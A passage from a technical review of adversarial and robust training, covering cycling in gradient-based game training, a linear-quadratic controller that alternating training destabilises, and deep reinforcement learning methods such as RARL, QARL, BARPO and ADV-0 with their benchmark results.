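Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, over 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to go equally far around the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 5%.

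Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. If the steps were infinitely small, the players would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A step of finite size follows the tangent to the circle, so it always ends slightly outside it.

The delivery robot's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so its spiral eventually runs along the edges. Starting from p = q = 1/2 with a step size of 0.1, the robot's probability of taking route A falls to 0 at the sixth step and reaches 1 at the twelfth. Its worst-case return is 1.5 at the start, 1 at the sixth step and 0 at the twelfth. The final policy's robustness therefore depends on when the designer stops training.

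In alternating training, the adversary responds to the agent's new choice:

x′ = x + ηy, y′ = y − ηx′.

Substituting these into x² + y² + ηxy shows that this quantity never changes. For η below 2, the points where it has a given value form an ellipse, so the players keep moving around the ellipse they started on. They stay close to the equilibrium but never reach it. With η = 0.1, the ellipse is almost a circle, with its longest radius about 5% longer than its shortest. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners widely prefer alternating updates for image-generating networks, although most of the theory concerned simultaneous ones.

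Gidel and colleagues also prove that the average of the points on the alternating path approaches the equilibrium, and that its distance from the equilibrium after t steps is roughly proportional to 1/(ηt). Averaging doesn't help with simultaneous steps, because the path moves away from the equilibrium faster than averaging can offset.

Extragradient, which uses the gradients from after a trial step, does reach the equilibrium:

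x′ = x + η(y − ηx), y′ = y − η(x + ηy).

The squared distance now shrinks by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴ per step. With η = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.61 times the original. Each step needs two gradients, so the gradient computations used for 100 simultaneous steps are enough for only 50 of these, which reduce the distance to about 0.78 times the original. (Gidel and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer gradient computations because it reuses the gradient from the previous trial step.) Larger steps can shrink the distance much faster in this game. With η = 0.7, it halves about every five steps, though at η = 1 it stops shrinking.

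### Noise and curvature

Noise weakens this result. Suppose each gradient has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. For small η, each extragradient step removes a fraction η² of the squared distance to the equilibrium and adds about 2η²σ². These effects balance at a typical distance of about 1.4σ whatever the step size, so smaller steps don't bring the players any closer. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) points out that earlier work had analysed noisy extragradient only in special cases, and studies a version that averages the players' positions and periodically restarts the average.

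The cycling also depends on the game having no curvature, meaning that each player's return is linear in its own number. Subtracting μx²/2 from xy and adding μy²/2 slightly penalizes each player for moving away from 0. Simultaneous steps then multiply the squared distance by (1 − ημ)² + η². With η = μ = 0.1 this is 0.9901, exactly the factor for extragradient without the extra terms. A little curvature of the right kind can turn an outward spiral into an inward one, and the entropy terms in the previous section work in a similar way. So the example doesn't prove that simultaneous training of neural networks must cycle. Researchers are still developing learning rules for games like this one, including *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (2026).

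### A stable controller that an adversary can destabilise

In a control problem, bad training can do worse than circle the solution. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues in linear-quadratic control, where the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. In their one-dimensional example, the state x might be how far a robot leans from upright. The agent applies a control u, the adversary applies a disturbance w, and

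x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t − 0.45u_t − 0.15w_t,
cost at each step = x² + u² − 2.0736w².

The problem uses costs instead of returns, so the agent minimises and the adversary maximises. As in the H-infinity game described earlier, the adversary's disturbance is penalised rather than capped. If neither player acts, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step.

Each player's policy is a single number, K for the agent and L for the adversary, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Each step then multiplies the state by

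m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

The system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1, because the state then shrinks towards 0. The equilibrium is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834. There, m is about 0.36 and a run from x = 1 has a total cost of about 34.0. The cost isn't convex in K or concave in L, but under standard conditions every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, so training can't get stuck at a poor stationary point.

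A natural way to begin is with a K that keeps the system stable when there is no disturbance. K = −4.6 does this, with m = 0.63. Now hold K fixed and train the adversary from L = 0. The total cost from x = 1 is

(22.16 − 2.0736L²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15L)²),

where 22.16 is 1 + K². The cost is 36.7 at L = 0, 51.3 at L = 1, 102.6 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4. It grows without limit as L approaches 2.47, where m reaches 1. The adversary's gradient therefore leads it directly to the point where the system becomes unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar observed this even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

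The same failure appears if we try to calculate the worst adversary directly. Let Px² be the highest total cost that any adversary can cause from state x, and let a = 2.7 + 0.45K be the multiplier without a disturbance. The worst total cost equals today's cost plus the worst total cost from tomorrow's state, so

Px² = (1 + K²)x² + max_w [ P(ax − 0.15w)² − 2.0736w² ].

If we solve the maximisation over w, this becomes a Riccati equation, the standard equation for such problems:

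P = 1 + K² + a²P / (1 − P/92.16).

The constant 92.16 is 2.0736/0.15². If P were above it, a larger disturbance would always gain the adversary more than it paid. For K = −4.6, multiplying out gives

P²/92.16 − 0.844P + 22.16 = 0.

The discriminant is 0.844² − 4 × 22.16/92.16, or about −0.25, so the equation has no real solution. K = −4.6 therefore has no finite worst-case cost, and the inner problem has no solution for training to find.

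Zhang, Hu and Başar call K robustly stabilising if the system is stable without a disturbance and the Riccati equation has a nonnegative solution P for which the adversary's one-step problem stays bounded (in this example, P below 92.16). In one dimension, we can check this by working out whether the adversary gains by pushing the system to the edge of stability, which takes a disturbance of (1 − |a|)/0.15 times the state. With K = −4.6, the adversary's penalty for this disturbance is 12.6 per unit of x², while the agent's state and control cost is 22.16, so the adversary gains and this K is not robustly stabilising.

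By this test, K is robustly stabilising between about −6.66 and −4.95. Without disturbances, any K between about −8.22 and −3.78 is stabilising. If the penalty on disturbances fell from 2.0736 to below about 0.83, no K would pass the test. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) similarly proves that, for systems with many dimensions and random noise, a controller with a finite worst-case cost exists exactly when a Riccati equation has a solution below a limit set by this penalty.

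### An agent that profits from a frozen adversary

A robustly stabilising start isn't enough for alternating training either. K = −6.6 narrowly passes the robust stability test, since pushing the system to the edge of stability would carry a penalty of 49.1 for the adversary and 44.56 for the agent. The Riccati equation gives P = 54.12, and the worst adversary is L = −2.5606. Zhang, Hu and Başar let each player make 100 updates per turn, enough for the adversary to reach this L.

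The agent then trains while L stays fixed. Since w = 2.5606x, the adversary's penalty is 2.0736 × 2.5606² = 13.6 per unit of x², which reduces the agent's cost by the same amount. The net weight on x² is therefore 1 − 13.6 = −12.6. States far from 0 were meant to increase the agent's cost, but with a negative weight the agent lowers its total cost by letting the state grow.

The table follows the agent's policy as K rises from −6.6. All costs are for runs that start at x = 1.

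| K | Cost against the frozen adversary | Multiplier m without a disturbance | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | 54.1 | −0.27 | 54.1 |
| −5.0 | 12.5 | 0.45 | 40.9 |
| −4.0 | 4.6 | 0.90 | unlimited |
| −3.5 | −0.8 | 1.13 | unlimited |
| −3.0 | −53.7 | 1.35 | unlimited |

The agent's observed cost falls all the way down the table. At K = −5.0 its policy is more robust than at the start. By K = −4.0 the worst case is unlimited, and at K = −3.5 the system is unstable without a disturbance. It remains stable against the frozen adversary only because the adversary's push now happens to oppose the growth of the state. At about K = −2.92 the system becomes unstable against the frozen adversary as well. Smaller steps don't prevent this, because each one still lowers the cost the agent is minimising.

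The agent gains from large states only because the adversary's penalty for disturbances counts in the agent's favor. The method of Pinto and colleagues caps disturbances instead of penalizing them, so this gain disappears. The agent could still overfit to the fixed adversary, as in the two-route game.

### A nested loop that converges, and how to start it

Zhang, Hu and Başar avoid both failures with a nested loop, which they call a double loop. The inner loop starts from a stable L, such as 0, and finds the adversary's best response L(K). The agent's step is then

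K′ = K − η · (gradient of the cost in K at L(K)) / (expected sum of x² over a run).

The division makes this a natural gradient step, and the inner loop also uses natural gradients. The adversary finds a new best response after each step, so the agent never has time to exploit an old one.

They prove that if the first K is robustly stabilising and η is small enough, every later K is robustly stabilising and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. The remaining distance is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/N after N agent steps, and faster near the equilibrium. In the example, the largest step size the theorem allows from K = −6.6 is about 0.018. With that step size, the agent's next three policies are K = −5.78, −5.66 and −5.59, and the first step lowers the worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0.

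The limit on the step size is essential because the worst-case cost is still low when the controller is close to losing stability. It is only about 65 at the edge of the robustly stabilising range, near K = −6.66, but unbounded just past it.

To find a starting point, they use the H-infinity norm, which measures the most that the system can amplify a disturbance, with both effects weighted by their costs. K is robustly stabilising exactly when this norm is below 1. In one dimension the norm is

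√(1 + K²) × 0.15 / (1.44 × (1 − |a|)),

where 1.44 is the square root of 2.0736. It comes to 1.33 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. Starting from any stable K, the designer calculates the norm slightly to either side of K, moves K in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this until the norm is below 1. With their step size of 0.007, the formula implies about 55 moves from K = −4.6. Once they had repaired this starting point, even the basic scheme, with one update per player, converged to the equilibrium quickly.

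This search needs only values of the norm, which engineers can estimate from data if they don't know the system. Zhang, Hu and Başar don't prove that it always succeeds, and the norm has kinks where its gradient doesn't exist. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) studies this kind of optimisation and applies it to H-infinity control. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) instead estimates the unknown system as it runs, and selects an estimate for which the game's Riccati equation has a solution. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) covers the related problem of training robust controllers without exact gradients.

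Simpler methods gave mixed results in the simulations. One update per player, simultaneous or alternating, usually worked from a robustly stabilising start and sometimes from other starts. But some runs with several adversary updates per turn failed even from a robustly stabilising start, so making the adversary somewhat stronger doesn't reliably make training safer. Zhang, Hu and Başar say it's still unclear what starting conditions these methods need. In a broader class of linear-quadratic games, *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) describes learning that oscillates indefinitely around a unique equilibrium when that equilibrium is locally unstable.

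In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), the reviewers reasonably object that an engineer who knows the system can use classical robust control and does not need adversarial training. They also point out that few real systems are linear everywhere. The example is therefore more useful for testing learning rules than for building controllers. The test is demanding in one respect, because the rules fail even with perfect information on a problem engineers already know how to solve.

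### Linear classifiers

Alternating full best responses can also fail in supervised learning. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a game in which a linear classifier sorts examples into two classes, +1 and −1, while an adversary shifts every feature of an example by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if the adversary can shift its average value to zero or past it.

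Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and ε is 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the adversary lowers it by 0.02 in the positive class and raises it by 0.02 in the negative class. The averages become −0.01 and 0.01, so the best classifier for the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the feature the other way, the averages become 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight turns positive again.

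Each player responds perfectly to the other's last move, and the sign of the weight flips every round. Balcan and colleagues prove that training doesn't converge if there are enough non-robust features and if the features' averages and the penalty for large weights meet certain conditions.

The game still has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. The equilibrium adversary shifts the feature by exactly 0.01, which makes its average 0 in both classes, so it carries no useful signal. This resembles the two-route game, where the equilibrium weather makes both routes equally good for the robot.

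Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier that labeled every unaltered example correctly but had 0% robust accuracy. They also tested a method that puts the formula for the worst shift directly into the classifier's objective, so that the adversary's response changes along with the weights. That classifier scored 70% on both measures, as expected if it relies on the robust feature.

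On images of handwritten zeros and ones, alternating training reached a robust accuracy of about 20% after ten rounds, compared with about 80% for the other method. The gap depended on how far the classifier optimised in each round. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well, but adding a second and then a third step each lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by roughly ten percentage points. The controller started from K = −6.6 fails for a related reason: a learner that optimises fully against a fixed opponent becomes too specialised to it.

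### From small problems to large networks

A neural policy can represent the rule u = −Kx, so a general proof that alternating training is safe for neural networks would need assumptions that rule out Zhang, Hu and Başar's example. The small problems don't show how often large networks fail in these ways. A large network's parameters can move in many more directions, its return may have helpful curvature, and its optimiser rarely reaches a full best response. Simulators also usually limit forces and end a run when the robot falls, so a loss of stability would appear as falls rather than as an infinite cost.

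Methods designed for small games have helped larger networks somewhat. Gidel and colleagues added averaging and extragradient-style steps to the training of image generators, and improved on an earlier system by 4–6% on two standard measures of image quality. Those networks aren't reinforcement learning agents, and the better scores don't show that cycling had limited the earlier system.

The linear-classifier result may also be linked to robust overfitting, in which a deep image classifier's robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes robust overfitting to the network memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops, and notes the similarity to Balcan and colleagues' explanation. But the link is only an analogy, because Balcan and colleagues' proof is limited to linear classifiers and exact best responses.

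## Deep reinforcement learning experiments: returns, robustness and training stability

We can't calculate the equilibrium of a game between two large neural networks, so we learn about these games by training agents and testing them. Most experiments use robots in the MuJoCo simulator, such as a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. The robots earn reward mainly for moving forward.

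### The alternating method of 2017

Pinto and colleagues called their method robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL. It uses the alternating training described earlier, with the agent taking the first turn in each round. Both players are neural networks that start with random weights. For each update, the program runs the simulator with both policies, records the states, actions and rewards, and uses them to improve the player whose turn it is. On most tasks, training ran for 500 rounds. The updates use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change a policy.

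Pinto and colleagues wanted the return to approach its value at the Nash equilibrium without solving for an equilibrium at each iteration. Earlier methods for Markov games solved a matrix game for every state in the data, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces. In the walker, the agent controls six joints and the adversary sets four components of force. With only five settings for each, the payoff table for a single state would have 5¹⁰ entries, or nearly ten million. TRPO needs only an estimate of how much better each action is than the policy's average. But there is no proof that the alternation converges, and the linear controller in the previous section shows that it can fail.

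"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compared RARL with TRPO alone on five tasks, training 50 agents per task with each method. The inverted pendulum was too easy to show a difference between them. On the other four tasks, RARL's agents had a higher average return even with no adversary present. The best RARL agent earned 5,444 on the half-cheetah, against 5,093 for the best TRPO agent, and 5,854 against 5,418 on the walker. On the hopper and swimmer, the best RARL agent was about 1% behind, but RARL's average was higher because fewer of its 50 runs ended with a poor policy.

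RARL's agents also generally did better when a new adversary was trained against each finished agent, and in separate tests that changed the robots' mass and the friction of the floor. The adversaries had learned sensible attacks. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, whereas a push the other way would have let it slow down.

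### Four other adversaries

RARL trains one agent against one adversary that pushes on the robot. Later methods changed parts of this arrangement.

ATLA, the method of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), keeps the alternation but has the adversary falsify the agent's observations. This prepares agents for attackers that learn, which can be far more damaging than hand-written attacks. In later tests by Li and colleagues, an ordinary hopper agent's return was 3,081 without an attack, 1,763 under a hand-written attack that searches for the observation that changes the agent's actions most, and 79 under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

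Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) replaced the single adversary with a population of adversaries and drew one at random for each run, to keep the agent from overfitting to one opponent.

M2TD3, which Tanabe and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the adversary choose simulator parameters such as mass and friction. The worst setting can jump from one end of the range to the other as the agent improves, so the method tracks several candidate settings at once.

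GRAD (Liang and colleagues, 2024) handles disturbances that are linked over time, such as a wind that changes only gradually, and aims at an equilibrium more directly than RARL does. It keeps a set of agents and adversaries, finds the equilibrium of the table game between them, trains a best response to each side's mixture, and adds these responses to the set. Suppose the set in the delivery robot example starts with route A and wind. The adversary's best response to route A is ice, and the robot's best response to ice is route B. Adding both completes the table, and in its equilibrium the robot takes route A a third of the time. With neural networks, the set never contains every policy, and each best response is only approximate.

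### An adversary that starts out random

A fully hostile adversary can keep an untrained agent from learning anything. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and makes it more hostile as the agent improves. The method, QARL, uses the entropy terms described earlier and gives the adversary's entropy a separate weight, τ. The adversary chooses each disturbance with a probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the agent's return under that disturbance.

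If the delivery robot takes each route half the time, it earns 2.5 in wind and 1.5 in ice. With τ = 10, the adversary chooses ice 52% of the time. With τ = 1 it chooses ice 73% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 it almost always does. QARL automatically lowers τ as far as it can while keeping the agent's average return above a threshold that the designer sets.

Reddi and colleagues compared five adversarial methods on 15 tasks, with ten runs per method. The table gives the average difference from soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trained here without an adversary. For the first column, they trained a new adversary against each finished agent. For the second, they changed properties such as mass and friction and used no adversary.

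| Method | Performance with a new adversary | Performance in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin noise (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues) | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Adversary's strength rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adversary's maximum force rises automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Starting with a less rational adversary worked much better than starting with a weaker one, although both make early training easier for the agent. In a maze where the adversary could blow wind at a four-legged robot, RARL ended with a poor policy. QARL's robot learned to brace one leg against the ground and could reach the goal in winds four times as strong as in training.

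Wu and colleagues later compared QARL with RARL on four tasks, with five runs each, and found a smaller advantage for QARL. Against a new adversary at test time, QARL's agents earned higher returns than RARL's on the half-cheetah (293 versus 268), slightly lower returns on the walker and the hopper, and about the same on a pole-balancing task.

### What worst-case training does to natural returns

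In their 2025 study of optimality and robustness, Li and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a simpler relative of TRPO) to train agents in two ways. Ordinary training maximised the natural return. Worst-case training used the max-min objective, with an adversary that could shift the agent's observations within a limit ε. They tested each agent against six attacks, and the last two columns give the return under the most damaging one.

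| Task | ε | Natural return, ordinary training | Natural return, worst-case training | Worst attacked return, ordinary training | Worst attacked return, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

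Worst-case training made every robot much harder to attack, but it also cut natural returns by 32% to 72%. Without an attack, the half-cheetah trained this way earns less than an ordinary one does under random noise (4,463). Pinto and colleagues had found that natural returns rose when the adversary pushed on the robot instead of falsifying its observations. Whether training for robustness lowers natural returns therefore seems to depend on the disturbance and the training method.

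Li and colleagues assume, as in their earlier work, that no permitted false observation changes the best action. If this holds, the two kinds of training have the same ideal solution, and the return is lost because training falls short of it, not because robustness requires the loss.

### A theorem about stationary points

They prove that worst-case training converges to a stationary point of the worst-case return. Let W(θ) be the agent's return against its strongest adversary when its weights are θ. After K steps with a suitable step size, the average expected squared length of the gradient of W is at most

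4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2M²δ/μ.

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, Δ is how far the starting policy's worst-case return is below the best achievable worst-case return, and L measures how quickly the gradient of W can change. Training for a hundred times as many steps reduces the first term by only a factor of ten.

The second term doesn't shrink with more steps. It depends on δ, which measures how far the adversary is from solving the inner problem, and on M, which measures how strongly the agent's gradient reacts to a change in the adversary. If the adversary is only partly trained, the agent follows the wrong gradient, and further training corrects this only if the adversary improves.

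The number μ comes from assuming local strong convexity, which means that near the worst disturbance, the estimated return rises at least as fast as a parabola as the adversary's parameters move away from it. An adversary that does almost as much damage as the worst one therefore has almost the same parameters, which keeps the error in the agent's gradient small.

The strong convexity assumption can fail for the robust policies that worst-case training is meant to produce. If a policy takes the same action whatever permitted observation it sees, the return is flat as a function of the adversary's choice, and a flat function isn't strongly convex. Li and colleagues discuss possible ways to relax the assumption.

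The theorem is also consistent with the result that stationary points are PPAD-hard to find, because it assumes that the adversary nearly solves the inner problem at every step, which removes much of the difficulty. The theorem doesn't explain the lost return. Ordinary training converges to stationary points of the natural return at the same rate, so the two methods must differ in which stationary points they reach.

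### Why training may stop at a poor policy

Li and colleagues argue that the strongest adversary changes the shape of the objective. A policy's worst-case return is never above its natural return, and the gap is small for robust policies and large for fragile ones. The adversary therefore barely changes the objective for robust policies but lowers it sharply for fragile ones, creating deep valleys that gradient-based training can't easily cross.

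Suppose a robot's gait improves in stages, with these invented returns:

| Gait | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shuffle | 2 | 2 |
| Fast shuffle | 4 | 3 |
| Unsteady run | 6 | 0 |
| Steady run | 10 | 10 |

The steady run is best by both measures, but only ordinary training reaches it, because the ordinary return improves at every stage. Worst-case training stops at the fast shuffle because the next stage would lower the worst-case return from 3 to 0. However, ordinary training doesn't favor the steady run over an equally fast gait that a single false reading would disrupt, a weakness the table doesn't show.

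Li and colleagues found this effect in a problem with two states and two actions, where worst-case training led about a third of starting policies to a stationary point with a low return. They also proved that in some problems the robust policies form two regions joined by a single policy, so any path between the regions must pass through it. The evidence for the simulated robots is less direct, because nobody can measure the return for every setting of a large network's weights.

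### A less damaging adversary

Their method, BARPO, keeps two levels but changes the adversary's objective. Its adversary ignores the return and looks for the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For example, it would make the agent pass a tree on the left instead of the right, a large change that may not lower the return, rather than cause a small steering error on a narrow bridge that may end the run. It is therefore often less damaging than the worst-case adversary.

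They justify the substitution with a bound on attacks that use small gradient steps to lower the return and change the action probabilities only slightly. Such an attack does damage at least proportional to the KL divergence it causes. Because the bound covers only attacks designed to lower the return, it doesn't show that the attack with the largest divergence does the most damage. The bound from the state-adversarial MDP supports the substitution better, because it shows that an agent can't lose much if no permitted observation changes its actions much.

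In practice, BARPO also mixes some of the ordinary objective into the agent's training. Unlike Stackelberg training, it treats the adversary's response as fixed when updating the agent.

The results for the half-cheetah separate the two changes. The values marked "about" follow from percentage differences that Li and colleagues report.

| Training method | Natural return | Worst attacked return |
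|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,048 | −213 |
| Worst-case adversary | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Worst-case adversary, with some of the ordinary objective | 4,997 | about 1,090 |
| KL adversary alone | about 3,600 | about 3,300 |
| KL adversary, with some of the ordinary objective (BARPO) | 4,837 | 3,181 |

Adding the ordinary objective to worst-case training restores almost all the natural return but barely changes the worst attacked return. Replacing the worst-case adversary with the KL adversary raises both. The KL adversary alone also raised both returns on the walker and the ant, but on the hopper it raised the attacked return by only 4%.

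BARPO's lowest return under attack was also higher than that of three earlier defences in all four tasks. It beat the next best by 4% on the hopper, 154% on the walker, 40% on the half-cheetah and 20% on the ant. Without an attack, BARPO's return was higher than ordinary training's on the hopper and the walker, and 4% to 7% lower on the half-cheetah and the ant.

Training against the worst case can get stuck before it finds the best worst-case policy. This result suggests that it did, because the agent does better in the worst case after training against a milder adversary. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother objective. Another possible reason is that the KL adversary's task is easier, because it can calculate the change in action probabilities directly from the agent's network, whereas a worst-case adversary has to rely on noisy estimates of future returns.

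### Easing off when the robot is about to fall

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues addressed a similar problem with RACER, which builds on QARL. Its adversary, described earlier, attacks less strongly when the robot is close to falling. On the walker, this gave higher and steadier returns than an adversary that did not adjust for risk. An adversary that attacked harder in risky states made training much less stable. The designer has to define risk separately for each robot, for example as a torso height below 1.2 for the walker.

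RACER's second change concerns the critics, the networks that estimate future returns. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Under attack, the two can drift far apart. If one estimates 100 and the other 60, SAC uses 60 even if the truth is 80, and the agent learns from values that are too low. RACER therefore adds a penalty proportional to

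(q₀ − q₁)² / (S + c),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is their average size and c is a small constant. Wu and colleagues describe this as roughly independent of the scale of the rewards. But if all rewards grow tenfold, the penalty also grows about tenfold while the critics' main loss grows a hundredfold, so the best weight for the penalty still depends on the scale.

RACER had the highest average return on all four tasks when each finished agent faced a new adversary trained against it, but the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. On the walker, RACER's average return was 300 and QARL's was 254, with a standard deviation of about 47 for each. With five runs per method, the standard error of that difference is about 30. On the other three tasks, RACER's lead over QARL is less than one standard error.

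Training can still be unreliable on the hopper task. RACER's average return was 190 with a standard deviation of 191, which suggests that some runs learned to stand and others barely did. Wu and colleagues say RACER depends less on how training starts, but its standard deviation on this task was higher than RARL's, which was 112.

### A convergence proof for an idealised driving game

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, from March 2026, applies the max-min approach to self-driving cars with a method called ADV-0. Its adversary starts from recorded traffic and proposes several paths that another vehicle might take. The adversary favours paths that would give the driving policy a low return, while a penalty keeps it close to realistic traffic. It learns from pairs of paths by raising the probability of the one that is worse for the driving policy.

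The paper proves that this game has a unique equilibrium and that training converges to it. The proof uses a contraction, as Shapley's does. It assumes that the adversary solves its problem exactly and that every policy improvement is exact. An appendix acknowledges several differences between this idealised game and the actual program:

- The game in the proof includes the penalty for unrealistic traffic in the shared objective, but the driver's training leaves it out.
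- The adversary in the program chooses from a limited number of sampled paths, whereas the proof allows every possible path.
- The program ranks paths using a quick geometric estimate of the driver's return, not a full simulation.

The estimate identified the worse of two paths 80% of the time. The driver's return was 29.9 when attacks were chosen using the estimate, compared with 27.6 when they were chosen using full simulations. The adversary therefore sometimes misses the most damaging path, even among those it has sampled. The program also selects a whole path for the other vehicle, whereas the adversary in the proof can choose again at every step.

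The paper also gives a lower bound on the return in real traffic, assuming that its traffic model closely matches reality. With γ = 0.99, the bound subtracts about 140 times the highest possible return, multiplied by the square root of the KL divergence between the adversary's traffic and the model's. The amount subtracted exceeds the highest possible return unless the divergence is below about 0.00005. An adversary that close to normal traffic could hardly change the traffic, so the bound is unlikely to be informative in practice.

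The experiments are more convincing, and cover six reinforcement learning algorithms with five runs each. In recorded traffic, agents trained with ADV-0 crashed in 15.9% of scenarios, compared with 20.9% for agents trained on recorded traffic alone. Against ADV-0's own adversary, the rates were 28.9% and 37.4%. The ADV-0 agents also crashed less often against three other traffic generators. Always choosing the most damaging path in training gave worse results than choosing paths with moderate randomness.

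QARL, BARPO, RACER and ADV-0 all train against something milder than the worst-case adversary for at least part of training, and all report that this improves results. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor similarly found that giving the adversary extra updates made performance worse. In deep reinforcement learning, the worst-case adversary defines the goal but doesn't seem to be the best one to train against.

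### Runs, spread and the strength of the attack

These studies measure robustness in different ways.

| Study | Training runs | Spread reported | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | 50 per task | Between runs, with percentiles | New adversary; changed mass and friction |
| Reddi and colleagues | 10 per method | Between runs | New adversary; changed conditions |
| Li and colleagues | 17 per method, median reported | Between 50 episodes | Six attacks on observations |
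| Wu and colleagues | 5 per method | Between runs | New adversary; changed conditions |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 5 for each of six algorithms | Between runs | Recorded traffic; four adversarial generators |

The spread between episodes shows how much one trained agent's return varies, but not whether a second training run would produce an equally good agent. Li and colleagues use the median of 17 runs, which keeps one lucky run from distorting the result, but a designer who can train only once also needs to know how bad an unlucky run may be.

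Testing only against weak attacks can make a vulnerable agent look robust. In Li and colleagues' tests, the ordinarily trained walker agent kept 97% of its return under the hand-written attack designed to change its actions the most, but a learned attack reduced its return from 4,662 to 336.

Learned attacks can miss the worst case too. Against BARPO's hopper agent, the two learned attackers reduced the return to 1,728 and 1,908. A simpler attack, which follows a learned estimate of how much damage each false observation does, reduced it to 1,340. All three had the same limit on how far they could shift the observations, so the two learned attackers can't have found the worst attack, and the simpler one may not have either. Under one attack, the hopper agent from worst-case training earned 3,156, more than the 2,101 it earned without an attack.

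The limits on the adversary also matter. Wu and colleagues cap the adversary's force at 0.005 in their pole-balancing task, compared with 1.0 for the other robots. Four of the six methods score about 498 on this task, so it hardly separates them. The SAC score also comes from runs without an adversary, so the table doesn't compare adversarial and ordinary training under the same attack.

We learn less about stability during training. Wu and colleagues tested their agents every five rounds, but in changed conditions without an adversary. They also plotted the agents' return when playing against the current adversary. Neither measure would reliably show the cycling described in the previous section. To detect it, a researcher would have to save agents throughout training and train a strong new attacker against each.

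### Do these agents reach an equilibrium?

A good return under known attacks doesn't show that the agent and adversary are at an equilibrium. An untested attack might do more damage, and a different agent might do better against the same adversary. Pinto et al., Reddi et al. and Wu et al. trained a new adversary against each finished agent, which is half of the two-sided test described earlier. None of the five studies reports training a new agent against the finished adversary, which is the other half, and none estimates exploitability.

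We can still roughly estimate exploitability from Li and colleagues' half-cheetah results. If the six attacks come close to BARPO's true worst case, the value of the game is at least about 3,181. The agent from worst-case training earned 1,079 under its worst attack, so its exploitability is at least about 2,100, which is more than its natural return. The agent was still far from a solution, even though it had trained directly on the max-min objective.

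The driving study provides a different kind of check, by testing two versions of the agent against two versions of the adversary. In one version of each, the adversary learned from pairs of paths during training. In the other it only selected among paths from a fixed traffic model. The average returns were:

| | Fixed adversary | Learning adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with the fixed adversary | 41.03 | 39.01 |
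| Agent trained with the learning adversary | 44.60 | 43.47 |

The pair in the lower right is a Nash equilibrium of this two-by-two game. The agent would earn less if it switched rows, and more if the adversary switched columns. But each player has only two options. A third adversary might reduce the return well below 43.47, and a third agent might raise it.

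## What training against an adversary costs, and what cheaper methods give up

A learning adversary needs its own practice in the simulator, so training against one takes more simulation than ordinary training. If the agent needs T environment steps and the adversary takes k steps for each of them, the total is

(1 + k)T.

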